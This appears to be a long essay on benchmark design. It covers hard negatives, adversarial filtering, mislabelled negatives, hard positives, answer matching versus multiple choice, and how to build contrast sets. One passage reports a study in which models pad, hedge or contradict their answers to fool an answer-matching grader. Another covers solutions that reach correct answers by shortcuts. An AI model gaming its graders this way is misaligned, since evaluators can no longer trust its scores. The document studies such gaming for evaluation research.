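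Some of the deleted items probably did contain cues. Le Bras and colleagues tested models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other. Training on the filtered data raised accuracy on all three parts of HANS, from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%. Training on a random sample of the same size lowered accuracy on all three. On most of their other tests, the filtered data made little difference.

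But an item can be predictable without being flawed. AFLite deletes any item that the classifier can answer from the language model's numbers, whether these reflect a cue or the meaning of the sentences. When Le Bras and colleagues applied it to photographs, it tended to remove typical pictures of monarch butterflies, which are good examples, and keep unusual ones, such as a cocoon. Mislabelled items can also survive, because a good classifier may be marked wrong on them when its answer is right. If 2% of SNLI's labels were errors and all of those items survived, they would make up 6% of the filtered set.

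#### The filter as a competitor

Filtering also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of items and make independent errors. If researchers delete every item the first model gets right, it scores 0% on the remaining items, while the second still scores 80%. Something close to this happened with Ovcharov's law exam, where Claude Haiku scored below chance on the questions it had helped select.

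The effect is smaller when models make the same mistakes. BERT-Large was the filter for *HellaSwag* and still got the highest score of the models tested, while an older model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored only 33% on *HellaSwag*. However, when the smaller BERT-Base filtered part of the data, BERT-Large scored 63%, compared with about 41% when BERT-Large was the filter. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model did the filtering.

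The problem extends beyond automatic filters. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes a method in which people write the items, learn immediately whether a model can answer them, and have an incentive to make it fail. The inference benchmark ANLI used this method with BERT and RoBERTa. Such items can be excellent questions, but the model's weaknesses still influence which ones end up in the test.

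### What models learn from hard negatives

A model trained on hard negatives has many chances to learn the traces they contain. Hsieh and colleagues examined this with NegCLIP, a method that adds altered captions to CLIP's training. They trained three versions with different kinds of rule-based edits and compared each with a CLIP trained on the same photographs and captions without the edits. The table shows how many points each version gained over that CLIP on a test with edits from the same rules, and on SugarCrepe.

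| Edits in training | Gain on the same edits | Gain on the closest SugarCrepe edits |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | +17.5 | +3.5 |
| Swapped words | +25.7 | +5.4 |
| Added negation | +38.4 | +0.3 (added words) |

Training with negation brought accuracy on negated captions to 99.5%. Since every altered caption contained a word such as "no" or "not", the model could have just learned to reject any caption containing one. SugarCrepe has no negated captions, so the last row compares two different kinds of edit.

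Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models learned the artefacts of the rules. This conclusion is supported by the two tests' use of the same original captions, but ChatGPT may also have chosen different kinds of replacement. If so, some of the lost gain could reflect real learning that was too narrow to transfer. Testing NegCLIP with unrelated pictures would help separate these explanations. If it still scored the original captions higher, it would be responding to how they were written.

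CompoSET offers some evidence that a little of the gain is real. Delisle and Perona conclude that this kind of training doesn't transfer, because NegCLIP passed 7.0% of the time and a CLIP trained on other data passed 7.8%, but that CLIP also processes pictures in finer detail. The version with the same architecture as NegCLIP passed 4.4% of the time, 2.6 points less than NegCLIP. NegCLIP's additional training on ordinary captions could account for some of that difference.

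In COMPASS, CE-CLIP, another model trained on hard negatives, scored 5 to 20 points higher on full captions than on the sets of short ones, while most other models did better on the short ones. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that CE-CLIP's training improved its joint reasoning. It might instead have learned to recognise altered captions when they are long enough to resemble those in its training.

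Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, avoid the problem by training without altered captions, so the model has no machine-made edits to recognise. They argue that gains from hard negatives are often specific to one benchmark and can damage a model's general abilities. Their method matches pictures with short phrases from real captions, such as "a red couch". Matching each word separately is often not enough, since many pictures contain both a couch and something red.

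#### Recognising generated text in search

The worst failure comes from search. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small retrieval models to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones. They varied the source of the negatives and measured NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Negatives in training | Average NDCG@10 on four benchmarks |
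|---|---|
| 15 random documents | 62.8 |
| 15 documents mined by keyword search | 64.7 |
| Generated documents only | 1.7 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated | 63.1 |

Training on generated negatives alone left the models almost unable to search. They probably learned to tell human from machine writing and made little use of the query, which doesn't help when every document in the collection is human-written. Adding only three generated negatives to the 15 mined ones cancelled most of the benefit of mining.

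Zhang and colleagues tracked how much influence each negative had on training. A generated negative had slightly more influence than a mined one at first, but less than a hundredth as much by the end, because the model had learned to give generated documents very low scores. They also used a separate encoder to group the documents by meaning, and 24% of the generated negatives fell into groups that contained only generated negatives.

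To remedy this, they have a language model list what a document must contain to answer the query, then write a document that breaks one of those requirements and imitates the style of real documents. They also add a training term that keeps the generated negatives from clustering at particular similarity scores. With 15 mined negatives and three generated this way, the average rose to 66.6. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the full method scored 59.0, compared with 57.6 without the extra term, 57.1 with ordinary generated negatives and 56.8 with mined negatives alone.

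The improved documents looked much more natural, and only 3% fell into groups of their own. But training on them alone still gave an average score of just 11.5, with scores near zero on two of the four benchmarks. Negatives can therefore look well mixed with real documents under a fixed encoder even when a model in training can tell them apart.

Style may be only part of the explanation, because many of the ordinary generated negatives were also vague or off topic, and so easy to reject for legitimate reasons. If the language model also rewrote the relevant documents, they would share the style of the generated negatives. Those negatives should then keep much more of their influence during training if style is the main cue.

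## When does failing on hard negatives show a lack of understanding?

Cues in hard negatives can help a system score higher without understanding. Because other faults can lower the score of a system that does understand, a low score is evidence of a missing concept only after a tester has ruled out those faults.

### The answer key may be wrong

The more similar a negative is to the positive, the more likely it is to actually be correct, especially if nobody checked it. MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages, is a typical example. For each query, a person looked at a few passages from a search system and marked the relevant ones. Every other passage counts as irrelevant, including relevant ones that the person never saw.

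Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, looked for false negatives in six data sets that developers use to train search systems. A cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each query's hard negatives with the passages marked as correct. The stronger GPT-4o then rechecked every query where the cheap model had found a possible false negative. It confirmed at least one for 67% of the queries in MS MARCO, 33% in Natural Questions and 3% in SciDocsRR. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 56%, but its table lists 326,301 of MS MARCO's 485,823 queries.)

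The share of individual negatives with wrong labels was much smaller, roughly 6%, because each MS MARCO query has 25 negatives and an affected query had about two false negatives on average. That rate can still make a test with many options unreliable. If each negative independently has a 6% chance of being a correct answer, a question with ten negatives has a 46% chance of containing at least one false negative.

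These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgments. Three people assessed 670 of the pairs, and their agreement with GPT-4o was only 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One query asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, and GPT-4o wrongly accepted passages about other food magazines. In another case, the original label was wrong. The query asked when the leading professional ice hockey league began, and the passage marked as correct gave 1997, the year one of its teams was established. A passage marked as incorrect gave the right answer, 1917. On balance, the corrections seem to have helped, since search models trained on the relabelled data scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher out of 100.

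In *ARHN* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model relabeled an average of 3.1 negatives per query as positive, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family relabeled 1.6. *ARHN* attributes the difference to mistakes by the smaller model. A person therefore needs to check a language model's estimate of how many labels are wrong.

*ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used crowd workers to find correct matches missing from COCO, a test of matching captions to photographs. COCO counts only one photograph as correct for each caption, although "A herd of zebras standing together in the field" fits several. Five image-text models each proposed their top five matches for about 1,300 captions and 1,300 photographs. Crowd workers judged 43,200 of these pairs and accepted 21,995, some of which COCO already counted as correct. The corrected test has 8.5 times as many correct photographs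 per caption and 3.6 times as many correct captions per photograph. It accepts pairs that workers rated "partially yes", so a stricter standard would have added fewer matches.

With the original labels, one version of CLIP had a correct first choice 40.3% of the time, and PCME, another image-text model, 39.5%. With the corrected labels, and on the sampled captions and photographs, CLIP scored 67.1% and PCME 78.7%. Many of their apparent errors had been correct answers, and PCME went from slightly behind CLIP to well ahead. Both models had helped to propose the new matches, so taking part in that step doesn't explain why PCME gained more. Among the 25 models that Chun and colleagues tested, about one pair in six changed order.

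Checking the negatives in advance largely avoids this problem. Safavi and Koutra had two outsiders review 100 candidates for their false facts. The outsiders agreed with 89.5% of the labels on average, and most disagreements were about facts that the researchers had cautiously labeled true and so kept out of the negatives. Only about 2% of the candidates were labeled false by the researchers but true by an outsider. Wrong labels therefore probably explain little of the 13-to-19-point fall in that experiment.

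### People may fail or disagree

Even a carefully made answer key may record only one of several reasonable judgements. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl also cite research that found significant ambiguity in 20% of items across several inference data sets. A system can give a different answer from the key on such an item and still understand both sentences.

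Selecting items for difficulty makes this worse. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* applied the filter AFLite to the SNLI and MultiNLI test items, each of which had labels from five people. When the filter used a stronger model, the labellers had agreed less on the items that remained.

A tester needs human scores on both the easy and hard versions of the same items. Suppose a system scores 98% with easy negatives and 75% with hard ones. If people drop from 99% to 78%, the hard items are probably unclear or difficult. If people still score 97% on the hard ones, the cause is the system or the way it took the test.

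Matching or beating people on ambiguous items is weak evidence too. Bowman and Dahl point out that a system can learn from training data which label annotators usually choose. It may then beat every individual person, because people give their own judgement while the system predicts the majority's.

The human scores also have to come from real people under comparable conditions. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the bias of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation". It argues that critics have examined AI performance closely but paid little attention to how researchers select and score the human comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and how their test differed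 from the model's. Such differences can matter a good deal, as they did for the people who only skimmed the instructions for Bongard-LOGO.

### The system may react to edits, not meaning

A system that rejects anything that looks edited will do well on hard negatives, but it will fail on hard positives, where the same kind of edit keeps the meaning and so the correct answer is the opposite. A test made only of hard negatives therefore can't distinguish this shortcut from understanding.

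Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added hard positives, which are edited captions that are still correct, to two existing image-caption tests. In one test, the edits replace a word or phrase. For a picture captioned "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative changes "next to" to "far from", and the hard positive changes it to "near". In the other test, the edits change the word order. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard negative is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat". A model passes if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one.

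On replaced words, CLIP's accuracy fell from 61.6% with only the original caption and the hard negative to 46.8% with all three captions. Chance accuracy also fell, from 50% to 33.3%. When accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, CLIP fell only from 0.23 to 0.20, though Kamath and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy as a serious loss.

A better comparison sets each correct caption against the wrong one separately, which keeps chance at 50%. The published figures are enough to calculate it. Let O be the share of pictures for which the original caption beats the hard negative, A the share for which both correct captions do, and B the share for which exactly one does. Only the original wins in O − A of cases, so only the hard positive wins in B − (O − A). Adding the cases where both win gives the hard positive's total:

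A + B − (O − A) = 2A + B − O

The table shows how often each correct caption scores higher than the hard negative. DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP trained on hard negatives and additional generated captions. Kamath and colleagues trained the last two models.

| Model | Replaced words, original | Replaced words, hard positive | Changed order, original | Changed order, hard positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
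| CLIP | 61.6% | 55.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 50.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with hard negatives | 73.9% | 58.5% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 63.9% | 73.2% | 71.9% |

On replaced words, DAC-LLM is 26 points better than CLIP by the usual measure, but it does no better than guessing when the correct caption also contains a replacement. Kamath and colleagues think this is because every edit the model saw in training made the caption wrong, so detecting edits was enough. A model they trained only on hard positives learned that edits never matter. Training on both hard positives and hard negatives gave the best result on hard positives, but this was still far below the human level. Two experts ranked the three captions for 200 pictures, and both were right on 97% of the replacements and all of the changes in order.

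For changes in word order, by contrast, training on hard negatives raised accuracy by more than 10 points on both the original and the reordered captions. Kamath and colleagues conclude that oversensitivity spreads from one kind of edit to the other, but these results offer little evidence of that. The gain needn't reflect understanding either, because a model can reject an "open cat" as implausible without using the picture. Hard positives expose a model that reacts to edits in general, but they can miss one that reacts to odd wording.

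Hard positives can also introduce cues. Kamath and colleagues replaced some of the most common attributes and relations with synonyms, such as "chestnut" for "brown", so a model that prefers common words would tend to score the hard positives too low. Including synonyms more common than the original word would test for this preference.

Edits meant to preserve meaning need human checks as much as hard negatives do. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) altered sentences automatically to make models misjudge them without changing the right answer. On a sentiment task, checking removed about 86% of the alterations that had fooled a model.

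### The items may come from one model's mistakes

A benchmark built from one model's mistakes understates that model's ability, as Claude Haiku's score on the law exam showed. Bowman and Dahl object mainly to the effect on other models. A new model can top such a benchmark by making fewer errors than the selecting model or merely by making different ones, because the benchmark lacks the items that would reveal its new errors. Bowman and Dahl worry that this encourages developers to build models that are "different without being better". Selecting items this way can also remove those that test skills the task requires but the selecting model already has.

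*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets* tested how serious these effects are with 18 models on four benchmarks, using each model in turn as the filter. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%. A system usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter came from the same pretrained model. The order of the other models also depended on the filter.

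ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool particular models, showed a similar effect. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on the two rounds written to fool it, while most other models scored near chance. A model that simply didn't know the answers would score near chance, so RoBERTa-Large's much lower score suggests that theoversampling of items it got wrong was responsible.

The case for such items is that models make real errors on them. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the ANLI benchmark, set out to collect items that a model misclassifies but another person would classify correctly. It presents the benchmark as a way to measure progress even for kinds of model that don't exist yet.

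The filtering study also offers a partial defence. After filtering with strong models, MultiNLI scores were so close that a few items could change the ranking, so some reshuffling was to be expected. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher. The study suggests filtering with a combination of different models, although such a filter would still favour items on which people disagree. Bowman and Dahl themselves see a use for contests that compare how hard it is to find valid items that each of several systems gets wrong, since people then search for each system's errors separately.

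These replies justify collecting the items, but they don't make the score of the model used to select them comparable with other models' scores. The simplest check is to test each model on items selected without it. Beňová and colleagues did this by separating a model's own wrong results from those of other models.

### The failure may lie in seeing, reading or answering

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates this with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They expect the unsupported object to fall, but their poor motor control hides this knowledge when they handle toys.

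People and AI systems have different limits. A person viewing a photograph sees only the centre of the visual field sharply, while a machine may receive the whole image at the same resolution. An image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually answer more freely. Firestone recommends placing human limits on machines, machine limits on people, or adapting the task to each.

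A tester can keep the distinction that a hard negative tests and change only the rest of the task. If a system accepts a picture of someone carrying a ladder as "carrying a surfboard", it may have mistaken the ladder for a surfboard. Asking it what the person is holding would show whether it did. Scoring only the pictures whose objects and actions it identified correctly would then better measure its understanding of the concept. Replacing the picture with a written description can also help, but a description that says "carrying a ladder" already identifies the object and action for the system.

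Similarly, a tester can test the same distinction in a short passage instead of a long document, or replace a complicated answer format with a simple one. The format mattered in LogiHard, where models often judged individual statements correctly but failed to select every valid combination.

If the score stays low after such changes, there is stronger evidence that the concept is missing. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose human family taught him sign language because his vocal tract might have prevented him from speaking. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so an unsuitable vocal tract could not be the only reason he failed to learn human language.

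### If a system prefers the cue, does it understand the concept?

Suppose a system correctly recognises running animals in images with the background removed. When the background is present, it accepts any image of a field and rejects any image of a kitchen. It would accept the children running in the field and reject the dog running in the kitchen, although it can apply the concept when the cue is missing.

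One view is that this system understands the concept but doesn't always use it. Relying on a background that is usually informative is a sensible way to save effort, and people also judge by context when they are in a hurry. We excuse this habit in people, so denying understanding to a system that has it would be anthropofabulation.

The opposing view considers how a system behaves in use, and holds that understanding a concept includes knowing which features are irrelevant to it. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a newsletter article, describes a system that classified skin cancers from photographs and used the presence of a ruler as an important cue. The system might also have been able to judge a tumour without the ruler, but if it follows the ruler whenever there is one, it could misdiagnose a harmless mole because someone had measured it. A doctor knows that a ruler has no bearing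 on whether a tumour is malignant.

The two views partly address different questions, one about what a system can do and the other about what it actually does. Networks can learn information that they don't use, as in the experiment that paired digits with photographs.

Under the working definition, understanding means following the concept when cues suggest a different answer, so the system that relies on fields and kitchens fails. That is the right standard for deciding whether to rely on the system. But failing it doesn't show that the system lacks the concept, because the system succeeds when the cue is absent. To show that it lacks the concept, a tester would have to remove the cue and find that the system still fails. It also helps to repeat the conflicting items with an explicit instruction to ignore the background. If the instruction corrects the answers, the system had the ability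 and may have misjudged what the task required.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | People who haven't seen the labels judge the negatives that the system accepted | They accept many of them too |
| The item is unclear or hard for everyone | People answer the easy and hard versions under the same conditions | Their accuracy falls about as much as the system's |
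| The system rejects edits | Add hard positives with the same kinds of edit | It rejects them about as often as the hard negatives |
| The items came from the system's own mistakes | Test it on items selected without it | Its score recovers |
| The problem is perception, length or format | Keep the distinction but simplify the input or the answer | Its score recovers |
| The system has the concept but prefers a cue | Remove the cue, then make it conflict with the concept | It succeeds without the cue and fails when they conflict |
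| The system lacks the concept | Use checked items without the cue, in a format it can handle | It still fails where people succeed |

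## Would it be better to drop the wrong answers?

Many of the faults described so far lie in the wrong answers, which can be too easy, give away the right one or turn out to be correct themselves. Chandak and colleagues propose dropping them. In their method, called answer matching, a system gets only the question and writes its own answer, so it can't pick the odd one out from a list of options. A second language model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as a reference answer.

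### Choosing, checking and producing

Chandak and colleagues argue that choosing an answer from a list is easier than producing one. They compare both tasks with checking, which means judging a single proposed answer. A perfect checker could also choose, by checking each option in turn, but the reverse isn't necessarily true, because choosing relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct. If a question has only one correct answer, a perfect producer could check any proposal by comparing it with its own answer, but a checker might have to try an enormous number of possible answers to find the right one.

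Writing an answer can be easier than judging one when many answers are correct. Almost anyone can write a true sentence about a news article, but judging whether a given sentence about it is true can be hard. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 wrote answers that people liked but often failed to pick the right summary. A test that only asked it to write summaries would have missed that weakness.

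### Can a model grade free answers?

Software can grade free-form answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, by fixed rules. Chandak and colleagues used these grades to test other ways of scoring the model Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how well each method agreed with the software, measured by Scott's π, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
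|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the free answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model does the same | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B checks each option separately | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chooses among the options | 0.26 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the last two methods. The graders in the first three rows judged the same written answer as the software, while in the last two the model had to attempt the question again, and even two free answers from one model would sometimes disagree. But random variation doesn't explain why, in 85% of the disagreements with ordinary multiple choice, the model chose the correct option on a question it had got wrong in its own words.

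Two of the researchers graded answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best recent matchers agreed with the two graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Models that judged without a reference did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also reports that removing the official answer inflated scores and made grading unreliable, while removing only the detailed marking criteria made no measurable difference.

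Answer matching therefore depends on the reference answer being correct. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

A system might also try to fool the matcher. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had models pad their answers, hedge between several possibilities, or give the right answer first and contradict it later. These tricks usually lowered scores, but the smallest matcher, Gemma-2-2B, was far too lenient and accepted every answer in some sets. The tricks were fixed in advance, so a system trained against a particular matcher might find better ones.

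### What happens to scores, rankings and costs

Without options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model that Chandak and colleagues tested got about 60%. GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while some open models fell considerably. Rankings don't always change like this. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions about the news. Their accuracy dropped from 87% with five options to about 70% without options, but the main differences between the chatbots remained.

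Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, because models wrote longer responses when they could see options. They usually solved the problem first, and if their result wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one. In one case, a model calculated an entropy change of 2.88 joules per kelvin and chose the nearest option, 3.2, when the correct option was 0.

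Answer options can also lower a score. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a small model judged how urgently patients needed care. It was right 71.7% of the time when it answered in free text but only 55.0% with lettered options. Shuffling which letter stood for which answer raised its score with options to 69.8%, so the original lettering seems to have caused most of the drop.

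The largest drawback of dropping the answer options may be that many questions have to be dropped too. Without options, a question must be specific enough to answer and have only one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of the questions they considered when they filtered for this, and law, psychology and history lost the most. The new test therefore covers a different mix of knowledge, in addition to having a different format.

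*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the options are removed from less specific questions. On the video benchmark EgoSchema, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with options. Without them, two judging models rated 22.6% and 30.2% of its answers as at least mostly correct. Yet when a model matched each free answer to the closest option, 73.9% of the matches were correct. Some of those answers may have been wrong but still closest to the right option. Many others probably had the right idea but gave more or less detail than the reference answer.

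A compromise is to show a system the options only after it has worked on the question. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance if models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Piercy and colleagues tried something similar with agents that search through a video in several steps. Showing the options only at the last step gave scores within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, so most of the benefit of options came from the final choice rather than from a better search. The agents could still think about the options before choosing, which may be why late options helped them so much.

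#### Evidence from students

Research on student exams offers some independent support for free answers. In *Identifying academic success and underperformance*, van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2026) studied 902 medical students whose exam mixed multiple-choice questions with questions requiring a very short written answer. In a statistical model predicting students' average grades from both scores, the written-answer score had a weight of 0.63 and the multiple-choice score had a weight of 0.36.

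Those averages included the exam itself, and in two of the three years the written part varied more between students and so had more influence on the grade. In the year when both parts varied equally, the written answers still predicted grades better, but by a smaller margin, with weights of 0.59 and 0.46.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

Questions without answer options also allow shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines solutions that reach the correct answer by guessing, enumeration or numerical search instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The paper counts such a method as a shortcut only if it replaces an essential step and doesn't independently establish the answer. A method that merely differs from the reference solution is acceptable.

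To identify such cases, Ren and colleagues gave 300 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems to experts with PhDs, one expert per solution. The experts found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions. The researchers used these labels to refine a panel of three language models, which judged thousands of other solutions by majority vote. The panel didn't have the reference answers, and no model judged its own solutions.

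The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to *Humanity's Last Exam*. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they don't show how many correct answers came from shortcuts. On the harder problems, the share of solutions with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, and was 21.0% for GPT-5.5.

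Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. But a panel with those error rates would flag 17% of solutions even if none used a shortcut. The panel's real false-alarm rate is probably lower, since the expert sample had a deliberately high share of suspicious solutions, but a figure such as Gemini's 8.2% could still as easily be too high as too low.

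Yeadon and colleagues instead counted correct answers with false statements in the working. They found at least one false statement in 24 (16%) of 154 correct physics answers from three leading models. But a false step can be harmless, and a shortcut needn't contain one. When Ren and colleagues tried using an ordinary step-by-step error checker to detect shortcuts, it flagged 53% of the solutions that took no shortcut because they contained small errors.

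### Is a numerical search a failure of reasoning?

Some of these routes are plainly invalid. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next step gives x = 73, which happens to be correct.

In a subtler case from Ren and colleagues, a model was asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fitted and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled both out. The model was supposed to generate these wrong answers itself.

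The model's method is harder to fault in Ren and colleagues' main example of numerical search. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues object that this replaces the intended number theory and shows only that the candidate fits the given product. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer. Searching near the sixth root also made sense, because it must lie between the smallest and the largest of the six primes. By their own criteria, testing candidates is legitimate when it is an accepted method and the check is conclusive.

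A numerical search should therefore count as a failure if it leaves other answers possible, as with the salt. If it rules them out, the system has solved the problem, though it may not have shown the skill the examiner had in mind. The examiner can test that skill by asking for a general proof or using numbers too large to search.

Ren and colleagues also told three models to avoid shortcuts and to decline if they had no rigorous solution. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Since that share didn't rise, the models evidently had few rigorous solutions that they weren't already using. The lost correct answers weren't necessarily all lucky guesses, because a model avoiding shortcuts can also give up a conclusive search.

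### Which claims still need wrong answers

A free-form answer shows what a system can produce, but not which other answers it would accept. A system that correctly describes a photograph as "a man carrying a surfboard" might also accept that description for a picture of a man carrying a ladder. Testing whether a system can tell two things apart requires testing it on both.

Classifiers, concept detectors and search engines have to reject things as well as accept them. A detector tested only on positives could get full marks by always answering yes. If it is tested on a few positives among many negatives, it can score well by always answering no. When Balepur and colleagues used language models to look for writing faults in student exam questions, always answering "no fault" was 93% accurate. Gemma-3 27B was also 93% accurate, but its agreement with people was almost exactly at chance level.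 A search engine has to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones, so removing the irrelevant ones would leave nothing to test.

| What the score should show | Better format | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows a short, unique answer | Free answer compared with a reference | The reference is wrong or the question is too vague |
| The system can derive or prove a result | Free answer, with the working graded too | Graders disagree about which methods count |
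| The system can pick out the right answer among close alternatives | Choice among options | The options give the answer away |
| The system recognises a concept wherever it occurs | Yes-or-no judgments on single items | The system says yes too readily or too rarely |

Choosing among options requires only a relative judgment, because one of them is always right. This suits tasks where the real decision is also a comparison, such as choosing the better of two summaries. A spam filter, however, has to classify each message on its own, so single yes-or-no judgments match its task more closely. They also prevent the system from finding the answer by elimination.

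Where a question allows it, asking it both with and without answer options can reveal more than either format alone. A system that chooses the right option but can't produce the answer unaided may recognise it without being able to recall it, or may be using a cue in the options. A system that produces the right answer but then chooses a close wrong option has a weakness that answer matching alone would not reveal.

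## How should the negatives be chosen?

The right negatives depend on what the score is meant to measure. To find out whether a system follows a concept or a cue, a benchmark builder needs negatives that contain the cue. The same items can rarely also be used to estimate how often the system will be right in everyday use, because that estimate needs negatives like those the system will encounter there, most of which may be easy.

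For testing a concept, a builder can follow these steps:

1. Define the concept, and write down the claim that the score has to support. Without a definition, nobody can say whether a close negative is really wrong.
2. List the cues that a system could use instead of the concept, such as a keyword, the topic, the length or the grammar. A test can separate the concept only from cues that somebody has thought of.
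3. For each cue, write negatives that contain it but don't fit the concept, and positives that fit the concept but lack the cue. With hard negatives alone, a system could do well by rejecting anything unusual.
4. Ask people who haven't seen the intended labels to judge the items, and drop the ones they dispute. The closer a negative is to the concept, the more likely it is to be correct by accident.
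5. Measure how well a system does with part of each item missing, and how well simple rules based on the cues do. Writing the negatives may have introduced cues that weren't on the list.
6. Report the score on each kind of positive and negative separately. An average can hide a complete failure on one kind.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, advise builders to write such items before they release a benchmark. Repairs made after release usually come too late, because researchers have already designed models around the benchmark and may have drawn wrong conclusions from its scores. Writing the items early also lets builders say in advance which results would satisfy them.

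### A worked example: making a promise

Suppose the claim is that a system can recognise the concept "the speaker makes a promise" however people word the promise. The builder defines this concept as committing oneself, by saying the sentence, to do something or make sure it happens. "Mia promised to call" is then a negative, because the speaker only reports Mia's promise.

The obvious cue is the word "promise". Crossing it with the label gives four cells:

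| | Contains "promise" | Doesn't contain "promise" |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "I promise to call you tonight." | "I'll call you tonight, without fail." |
| Not a promise | "This film shows promise." | "The train left at noon." |

With 50 sentences in each of the four cells, a rule that labels a sentence a promise whenever the word "promise" appears is right on 100 of 200, or 50%. It wrongly accepts the film sentence and misses the promise to call "without fail". If the test had contained only sentences like "I promise to call you tonight" and "The train left at noon", the same rule would have scored 100%. Adding sentences like the film one, but no promises without the word, would have lowered its balanced accuracy only to 75%.

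These four sentences contain another cue, since only the two promises are in the first person. If the other sentences in each cell follow the same pattern, a rule that labels every first-person sentence as a promise scores 100% on a test where the keyword rule scores at chance. A test builder can look for such cues by training a simple word-count classifier on half of the sentences, testing it on the other half, and checking which words it relies on.

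Balancing each cue separately isn't enough. Suppose half of the promises are like "I promise to call you tonight" and half are like "Consider it done", while the negatives are half "This film shows promise" and half "I'll probably be tired tonight". Each cue now occurs in half of the promises and half of the negatives, so neither rule beats 50%. But a system that says yes when a sentence has both cues or neither gets every sentence right. To prevent this, the builder has to fill every combination:

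| Cues in the sentence | Promise | Not a promise |
|---|---|---|
| "promise" and first person | "I promise to call you tonight." | "Did I promise to call you tonight?" |
| "promise" only | "You'll have the money by Friday, and that's a promise." | "This film shows promise." |
| First person only | "I'll call you tonight, without fail." | "I'll probably be tired tonight." |
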